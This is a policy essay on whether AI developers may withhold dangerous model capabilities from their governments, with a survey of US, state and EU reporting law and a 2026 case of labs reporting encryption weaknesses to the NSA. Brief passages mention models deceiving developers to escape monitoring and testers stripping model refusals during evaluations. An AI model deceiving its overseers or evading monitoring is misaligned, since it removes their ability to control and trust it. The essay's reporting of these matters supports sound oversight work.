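# When, if ever, AI developers may withhold dangerous capabilities from their own government

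## What a developer can keep from its government

AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They test a model before releasing it and occasionally discover that it can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as find exploitable flaws in widely used software or help someone make a biological weapon. For a while, the developer may be the only one that knows. In the best-known case so far, in 2026, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and, according to Anthropic (2026), promptly reported them to the US government.

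Physicists argued before the atomic bomb about whether they owed their government such a report and how much it had to include. Biologists have argued about this since at least the anthrax attacks of 2001, and AI developers now face the same questions. Here, a developer's government means the state under whose law it operates, including the executive, legislature, courts and regulators. Withholding something means knowingly not giving it to that government.

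### What counts as dangerous, and how a test shows it

There is no standard definition of a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an early warning system, borrows wording from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and defines it as high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The title uses the term "dual-use" because some of these capabilities also help defenders, who can patch the flaws a model finds. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) lists much the same dangers and adds the loss of control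 over critical infrastructure.

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained, unprompted, that such definitions are too vague. A company unsure whether a finding counts may report far too much to avoid liability, or may withhold it because it doubts that the law would protect it for reporting.

Developers look for these abilities by running dangerous capability evaluations. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues expected these evaluations to become critical for keeping policymakers informed. Developers usually start with inexpensive preliminary tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan, under which staff run deeper tests if the preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous skill. In the deeper tests, they rework the prompts, train the model further and give it tools, to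 overcome its refusals and avoid underestimating it. The review criticizes the plan for not showing that these efforts match what a real attacker would try.

Overcoming refusals matters in these tests because a model may know hazardous facts and still decline to share them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, argues for this reason that knowledge, refusal and harm need separate measurements. A model that refuses every dangerous request from the public can still be dangerous if someone removes its refusals.

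Test results seldom show outright that a model has a dangerous capability. In biology, testers often work with harmless stand-ins. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which an outside firm asked OpenAI's model to modify, in simulation, the DNA of three benign organisms. Someone then has to infer what the model would do with a harmful one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI once announced that it had concluded the night before, from test results and expert opinion, that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in a model. By September 2026 its language was firmer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Between the first suspicion and a statement of that kind, a developer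 can honestly say that it does not yet know whether its model has the capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting the level that counts as dangerous before the test begins, which at least stops a company from changing it after seeing the results.

The danger does not wait for release. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months first; Anthropic had its Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, in internal use for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. During that time a thief could steal the model or an employee could misuse it, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

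### Six things to withhold

In a hypothetical case, a lab finds that its unreleased model can design a pathogen more transmissible than any known strain. Increasing a pathogen's transmissibility is one of the "experiments of concern" that the US National Research Council listed in 2004. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) uses these experiments to map the ethical risks of biology. The lab could keep any of six things from its government.

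A developer could withhold the fact that the capability exists, which would leave officials with no reason to ask about anything else. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, warns that without reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. If the developer disclosed only that the capability exists, health officials could ask DNA synthesis companies how well they screen orders, and intelligence agencies could look for foreign groups close to the same result. But even this fact is sensitive, because a leak would alert attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders have time only while attackers are unaware of a capability or cannot access a model that has it.

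Or the lab could admit that its model "raises concerns in biology" but withhold the test scores, the experts' judgements and the state of its safeguards. Officials would know that something was wrong but not how urgent it was. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the word "high" on a risk form, which one reader might take to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers give details of a model's capabilities, internal use, safeguards and governance, some in public reports and some in confidential reports to regulators.

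A lab can describe the danger fully without handing over the method. Here the method would include the pathogen designs, the prompts and extra training that produced them, and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who holds a copy to run it. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) recounts a precedent from biology. In 2011 two teams modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the studies without key details of the methods. (The board reversed its recommendation in 2012, and its advice was not binding either time.) Withholding the method from a government is harder. In a bioweapon scenario that O'Brien and colleagues work through, officials confirm the finding by experiment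 in a Defense Department laboratory, for which they would need the designs or the model. Without them, the state has to take the lab's word. Yet Miller and Selgelid observe that a country needs exactly the same knowledge to defend itself against a biological agent as to build a weapon from it.

Giving officials access to the model is a middle option between sharing test results and handing over the weights. Officials put their own questions to the model while the lab keeps the only copy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, works in roughly this way. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security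 Reviews* (2026) put the number of completed assessments at more than 40. Access lets officials find what the lab missed or played down, but how much they learn depends on which version they test. If the pathogen lab offered only the version trained to refuse, the testers would learn how well it refuses and little about what it can design. Labs can also limit access through its timing. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that the current voluntary federal review starts from a planned release, and wants disclosure to cover highly capable systems at any stage of development.

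Permission for a particular use is the only thing a developer can withhold from its government without concealing anything. Suppose a developer has told officials everything and let them test the model, and a military institute then asks to use it to generate new strains for vaccine testing. The developer refuses, or forbids that use by contract. The refusal matters less if the government can get the same service elsewhere. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the US government in 2026 as dependent on an AI company with which it was openly at odds.

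Finally, the lab could choose not to run the test, so that it has no finding to report and makes no false statement. This stretches the word "withholding", but ignoring it would leave a large gap, because a duty to report only what one knows gives labs a reason not to find out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that even while Biden's order was in force, companies never had to run specific evaluations or report particular capabilities. Labs can have good reasons not to test. A successful test creates hazardous knowledge that a thief might then steal, and *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines the dual-use problem to include creating such knowledge as well as spreading it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that checking a result can even be a crime, if the only way to confirm that a model can design an illegal substance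 is to make it. A lab that skips the test for such reasons should presumably also stop developing the capability, because continuing to train and use the model would leave the danger in place without the evidence of it.

Developers that keep information from the government usually do so for practical reasons rather than on principle. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared that government offices would leak their trade secrets, that their reputations would suffer, and that they would be prosecuted over what a test might turn up, such as classified nuclear information that a model had pieced together. The companies also had no clear office to report to. A lab that says it kept a secret for the public's sake often had a commercial reason as well.

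### Who in the state would receive it

"Telling the government" can mean telling very different people. A security agency is a military or intelligence body that both defends and attacks computer systems. In the United States, the most important one for AI is the National Security Agency (NSA). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe top models for dangers and handle a sudden encryption crisis. The NSA also does much of the world's most advanced code-breaking at its headquarters. So the agency best able to understand a warning about an encryption weakness also has the most use for that weakness.

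Civilian bodies have less of that conflict and usually less expertise. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory powers, so it can test a model but cannot order a company to change it. Civilian testing bodies are also becoming less distinct from the security agencies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that CAISI's mandate now centres on national security and that Britain has renamed its own testing body the AI Security Institute. For the pathogen, the natural civilian recipients would be the health agencies, which can prepare tests, vaccines and hospitals.

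A legislature needs some of the facts to pass laws, provide money and question the executive about what it did with a warning, even though it cannot patch software or make a vaccine itself. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, said that being told to fear advanced models was not enough for him to legislate on; he would need to know the actual threat. Courts are even less directly involved, because they see dangerous material only when it is part of a dispute before them. A judge can then read it in private, order a company to produce it, or rule that an agency had no right to demand it.

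O'Brien and colleagues propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, sort them and pass each to whoever can defend against the danger. A developer need not choose a single recipient. In the encryption case, according to VandeHei, the labs told both the NSA and CAISI.

### Why the state is not just another audience

Most writing on dangerous research is about whether to publish it, and the main argument against is that publication informs attackers along with everyone else. That argument is much weaker against telling a government, which can keep a secret, if imperfectly, and act on it for the whole population. A government can press DNA companies to screen orders or warn allies about a dangerous pathogen, and the public need not hear of it until defences exist. Evans and colleagues defend restricting a dangerous result to the people who need it to develop protection. Many of those people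 work for the state or depend on its money, so a good reason to keep a result from the public is often also a good reason to share it with officials.

Unlike the public, a government can order a developer to tighten security, delay a product or hand over more than it offered, and can punish it for refusing. According to VandeHei, the US administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. Once a developer reports a finding, it cannot take the report back or control what happens next.

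A government may also want the capability for itself. Miller and Selgelid include governments among those who might use research malevolently, and cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran from 1946 to 1992. A weapons programme could start from the same pathogen designs that a health ministry would use.

### Loyalty, misuse and accountability

Three considerations bear on the decision of the lab with the pathogen. The first is loyalty. The state protects the company, and in a democracy voters have chosen other people to make decisions about national security. Those people may also know more. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, gives the example of Australian scientists who accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The same technique might work on smallpox, so the risk of publishing depended on who might possess smallpox. That information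 was classified, so even conscientious scientists could not have judged the risk well.

But the state might misuse the capability for weapons, surveillance or repression. This risk varies greatly between governments and between agencies of one government, and a developer's estimate of it may be poor or self-serving.

Accountability concerns who decides and who can correct them. METR observes that society probably does not want a few people inside a company deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI. The same worry applies to a few people inside an agency. Evans and colleagues warn that officials who restrict information based on their own assessment of the danger, with no outside oversight, have a ready excuse for repression. Selgelid expects professional bias on both sides, with scientists favouring science and security officials favouring security.

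None of this settles what the law requires. Miller and Selgelid insist that morality and law are distinct, and that the law should not forbid everything that is wrong. The pathogen lab might break no law by staying silent, yet still do a grave wrong if an outbreak followed that a warning would have made less severe. It might also be right to refuse its designs to a weapons programme even if refusing broke the law. *The dual use of research ethics committees* lists stopping the research, informing public authorities and not publishing as separate duties, and a lab could meet any one of them while failing the others.

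Four positions on what the lab should do have serious defenders:

- It should tell its government everything, designs included, because decisions about national security belong to the state.
- It should report the capability and the evidence for it, but may refuse to let the state use the model for purposes it judges wrong, such as making new strains.
- It may withhold even the existence of the capability from a government that is likely to misuse it.
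- It should tell several bodies at once, for instance a health agency, a security agency and a committee of the legislature, so that none of them can bury or exploit the finding alone.

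## What the law requires developers to tell the state

If the lab with the pathogen is American, it can probably legally keep its discovery from the federal government. The United States has no general rule requiring private parties to report dangerous discoveries, but Congress has imposed reporting duties on particular industries. A maker of consumer products, for instance, has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Congress has passed no comparable requirement for AI capabilities. The federal government asks developers for early access to some models, a few states have passed laws on reporting accidents and risks, and the European Union requires more than either.

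### Silence and false statements

The closest thing to a general duty to report is the federal offence of misprision of felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. A dangerous capability is not a felony, and the courts require an act of concealment beyond silence, so the offence hardly applies to AI developers.

False statements are much riskier. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully tells a federal official something false about a material matter faces up to five years in prison, even when not under oath. The section also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A federal appeals court read those words narrowly in *United States v. Safavian* (2008), which matters for a company that tells officials only part of what it knows. David Safavian, a government official, had asked his agency's ethics office about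 a golf trip with a lobbyist and left out some relevant facts. Prosecutors argued that once he chose to ask, he had to disclose them all. The court disagreed, because no law or regulation specifically required him to, and overturned his concealment convictions. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements in connection with the same trip.

A developer that briefs officials voluntarily is in a similar position. The pathogen lab could decline a meeting with health officials, or attend and not bring up the pathogen. If an official asked whether the model could design one, the lab could refuse to answer but could not falsely answer no. It could give testers only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests, but it would risk prosecution if it told them this was the full model. The Supreme Court drew much the same line for investors in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), holding that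 under the main anti-fraud rule a half-truth can be securities fraud but pure silence cannot.

A congressional committee, a grand jury or an agency with subpoena power can order a company to produce test results it might otherwise keep private. Refusing can bring a contempt charge, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. But if a company has hidden the existence of a capability, officials are unlikely to know enough to issue a subpoena about it.

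### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The federal government required developers to report to it for a little under fifteen months, under President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. It applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences.

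These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the order required them to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other dangers. If the pathogen lab's model had passed the threshold, the lab would have had to report its test results, but not the pathogen designs. If it had run no tests, it would have had no results to report.

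A person who wilfully ignored a demand under the Act risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the prison term would matter to an executive.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have turned the duty into quarterly reporting, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty. The underlying Act remained in force, so a later president could try to reimpose the duty as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. No court has ruled on whether a law written for defence production can support a standing duty to report on AI. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defence contracts, which could matter to a developer that refuses the government a particular use of its model.

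### The executive order of June 2026

Trump issued his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model with advanced hacking skills, in April. Whereas Biden's order required reports, Trump's sets up a way for the government to test models itself if the developer agrees.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it with other offices. The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did.

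The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and others. A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still under development, but it cannot prevent the decision by declining to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to make the decision. Only the next step, giving the government access to the model, is voluntary.

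A developer that agrees gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order makes this access subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections, and to "use" requirements. The "use" requirements are important for a developer that is willing to show the state its model but wants to limit what the state does with it. However, the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so any limits on use would need a separate agreement.

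The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, which receive the model early. This is partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tools. The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

None of these steps requires a company to report what it has found. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a pandemic virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The pathogen lab could comply fully with the order without disclosing its discovery.

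The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It receives reports of vulnerabilities, checks them and coordinates the patches, so it is a natural place to report flaws found by a model. Participation is also voluntary. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that monitors executive power, points out that companies sharing information with GOLD EAGLE appear to depend on legal protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law. When the group sued on September 1, those protections were due to expire at the end of the month, and the Senate had voted to extend them only to December 11. A senior official had acknowledged that without renewal the effort was "fundamentally challenged". This uncertainty is unlikely to reassure companies that already fear liability for reporting.

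### The unpublished framework

The order only outlined the voluntary arrangement and required agencies to work out the details in a framework by early August. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy, an official conceded that the document was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government had shown it to selected AI companies.

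Some of the contents have leaked. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This would make the government's tests more realistic, but the tests would come after most of the developer's internal use of the model. The programme leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

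Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued when the agencies did not produce them. Matters still unclear in mid-October included which models the framework covers and who has access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. A developer that was not briefed therefore cannot know exactly what the government is asking of it, and Congress and the public cannot tell what the participating companies have agreed to share, or with whom.

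The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That goes well beyond the order, which offers the government early access only to covered models. Kosiba did not name the companies in the talks or say whether any had let the agency use an unreleased model. Defense One explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it against classified networks. A developer can watch and limit what the agency does on the company's own service, but may not be able to when a copy runs on government computers.

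### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

Law firms advising developers mostly took the order at face value. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told clients that the government had no veto over launches and that companies kept control of their release dates. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* found no penalty for staying out, but warned that a company that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

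Within weeks, the order's critics had better evidence. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The broad launch followed after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. The think tank doubts that OpenAI felt free to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. It leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already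 reached the same conclusion in June.

Just Security argues, on the other side, that a mandatory permit scheme would need a statute, that the order cites none, and that the courts would quickly stop an agency that tried to run one anyway. This is probably right about a formal permit. The argument helps a company less when the government's request is informal, because a court can review an order to stop a release much more easily than a phone call suggesting a delay.

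The critics' evidence is mostly about release, though, and less about disclosure. The June events showed that the government could use powers unrelated to the voluntary framework to keep a model from the public, but they did not create a duty to tell officials what the model can do. In practice, the pressure to disclose depends on a company's plans. A company that needs to sell its model has good reason to show it to the NSA first, but one that intends to keep a dangerous model in-house risks little by saying nothing.

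### California and New York

California was the first state to require reports from developers of the most capable models. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that reporting is meant to let the government monitor and respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

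Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as described in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If the incident puts people in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Finding in a test that a model can design a pathogen is not, by itself, an incident under this definition.

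Another duty is more relevant to the pathogen case. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among the dangers. The pathogen lab must therefore send a summary if it is large enough and has assessed the risks of its staff using the model. The law does not require it to send the designs or the weights, and the information could be almost three months old when the state first receives it.

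SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The attorney general's office may also pass developers' incident reports on to the federal government.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law in many respects, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies some marked differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. The 72 hours start when the company learns of the incident, according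 to CIO Dive. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law that requires incident reporting.

All of these laws could be short-lived. In a December 2025 executive order, the president asked Congress to override state AI laws, which a president cannot do by order alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would suspend state rules on developing models for three years and replace them with federal requirements on frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal was law in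 September, and in late October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described California, New York and Illinois as the states governing the most powerful models. If a federal law removed the state duties without adding a reporting duty, American developers would have to report almost nothing to any American government.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they offer their models there, although the EU is not their home government. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. From then on, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found and report serious incidents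 to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, within ten days for a death, and within fifteen days for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

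Signatories also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by about the time it goes on sale, describing its capabilities, its test results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This is the fullest account of a model's dangers that the main Western laws require. The Commission can ask for more documents and, if these do not satisfy it, order access to the model for its own evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike American law, the Act also punishes incomplete answers to a formal request, with the same maximum fine as for false ones.

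Much of this applies only if the model reaches the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and it mostly doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. If the pathogen lab never released its model, EU regulators might learn that a very large model existed but not what it could do.

Other governments' approaches vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, while Chinese law requires companies to tell the state about the software vulnerabilities they find.

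### Older powers over private discoveries

Long before AI, Congress gave the government some control over privately funded discoveries. Ordinary classification does not provide this control, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot classify a lab's finding about its own model until the lab shares it with the government or works under a government contract.

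The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must impose a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to publish or discuss the invention and holds up the patent. The order normally lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Act also lets inventors claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in effect at any one time in the early 2020s. Most cover inventions the government paid for, but some apply to private inventors. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device he had designed. After a public outcry, the government withdrew it within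 months.

A developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. AI companies usually protect their methods as trade secrets anyway, and people don't patent weaknesses in someone else's encryption. When the Act does apply, it stops an inventor from telling the public about an invention the state has already seen, which is different from requiring the inventor to tell the state.

The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. It defines "restricted data" as all information on the design of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies whoever produced the information and whether or not an official has classified it, so lawyers call nuclear information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design alone at home would hold restricted data from that moment,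 and could face prison for passing it on with reason to believe that this would harm the United States.

The same Act contains a rare general duty to report a discovery without being asked. Anyone, whether a private person or a contractor, who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must file a complete description with the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application in that time. If an AI model devised a better way to enrich uranium, its developer would apparently have to report the method itself, which is more than any law requires of the lab with the pathogen.

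The government tested the born-secret rule against a private publisher in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the design was restricted data even if every piece of it was public. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March, after weighing the harm of delaying the magazine's speech against the possibility that the article would help another country build the weapon. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September, and the article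 appeared that November.

As a result, no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it applies to people who never had access to government secrets. The question still matters to AI developers because a model can combine public facts as Morland did, only faster. A company whose model produces a plausible weapon design cannot safely show it to outside experts, and may worry about what its own staff can see. Its safest course is to tell the Department of Energy. But *The Progressive* is a weak precedent for controlling other kinds of AI research, because the injunction rested on a statute written for nuclear information, and Congress has passed no such statute for biology, cryptography or AI.

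The table shows how these rules apply in December 2026 to an American developer that sells its models in Europe and is large enough for the state laws to cover it.

| What the developer holds | What it must tell | What officials request | What it may lawfully keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a serious incident | California within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; the EU within 2 to 15 days under the code; New York within 72 hours from January 2027 | Reports of software flaws to GOLD EAGLE | Most incidents, from the federal government, unless a contract or an industry rule applies |
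| Knowledge that a dangerous capability exists | California, if it appears in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; the EU, at about the time of release | A check of the model's hacking ability by the NSA | Almost any capability, from the federal government |
| Test results and details of safeguards | The EU, in the report on each model; California, in summary | Whatever the unpublished federal framework asks for | Full results, from American governments, until a subpoena arrives |
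| Methods, designs and weights | The federal government, for nuclear inventions, within 180 days | No published request for weights | Everything else, until a subpoena or a formal EU demand arrives |
| Access to the model | The EU, if the Commission orders an evaluation | Up to 30 days' early access to covered frontier models; the NSA wants access to "all the models" | Access by any American agency |
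| Permission for a particular use | No standing duty | Agencies negotiate case by case | Permission, unless a contract grants it or the president invokes the Defense Production Act |
| A capability it has not tested for | The EU requires testing for systemic risks | Voluntary federal testing | In the United States, its ignorance, if it follows any testing plan it has published under California law |

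## The encryption weaknesses reported to the NSA in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government what their models had found out about encryption in 2026, although no federal law required them to. The public learned of this only on December 2, when the NSA issued a warning. The companies confirmed the findings three days later.

In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They run such tests to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They declined to publish exact dates, but VandeHei writes in Axios that the private talks with the administration date back to the summer. He adds that Google, to a lesser extent, also reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By his account, none of the companies had broken encryption,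 but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Why nobody can simply patch the mathematics

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret over an open line, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow in reverse. In RSA, which three MIT researchers invented in 1977, the easy direction is multiplying two very large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover the primes from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method, starts from a point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. An attacker has to work out that number from the first and last points.

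Cryptographers trust both methods mostly because decades of attempts to break them have failed. A mathematical weakness is a way to do the reverse calculation faster than cryptographers believed possible, and its severity depends on how much faster. The best known general attack on a standard 256-bit curve, without a quantum computer, takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. A shortcut that reduced this to 2^100 steps would make the attack about 270 million times faster, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. Nobody has published the size of the 2026 shortcuts, so these figures only illustrate how a finding can alarm cryptographers without yet putting bank accounts at risk.

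A vendor can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the code and sending out an update, without changing the design. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even one that follows the standard perfectly. Longer keys can help for a while. In its December guidance, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The lasting remedy is a different algorithm, which both ends of every connection must support, including equipment that has the old method built in for its whole working life. The NSA has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

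New encryption also cannot protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for thirty years is therefore at risk even if attackers may not be able to decrypt it for another ten.

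Cryptographers designed the replacements to withstand quantum computers, according to NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could do both of the reverse calculations quickly. The replacements are therefore based on other problems, many of them about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST has been issuing post-quantum standards since 2024. The new standards also help against the weaknesses the labs found with AI, because they use different mathematics that, according to the labs, does not share the flaws.

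There are also some doubts about the new mathematics. On November 30 Anthropic published papers, also based on work by unreleased models, describing a theoretical attack on the problem behind two of the lattice standards. The company said it was "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A group of independent cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. The papers are unrelated to the secret findings, although many people confused the two that week.

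### Five days in December

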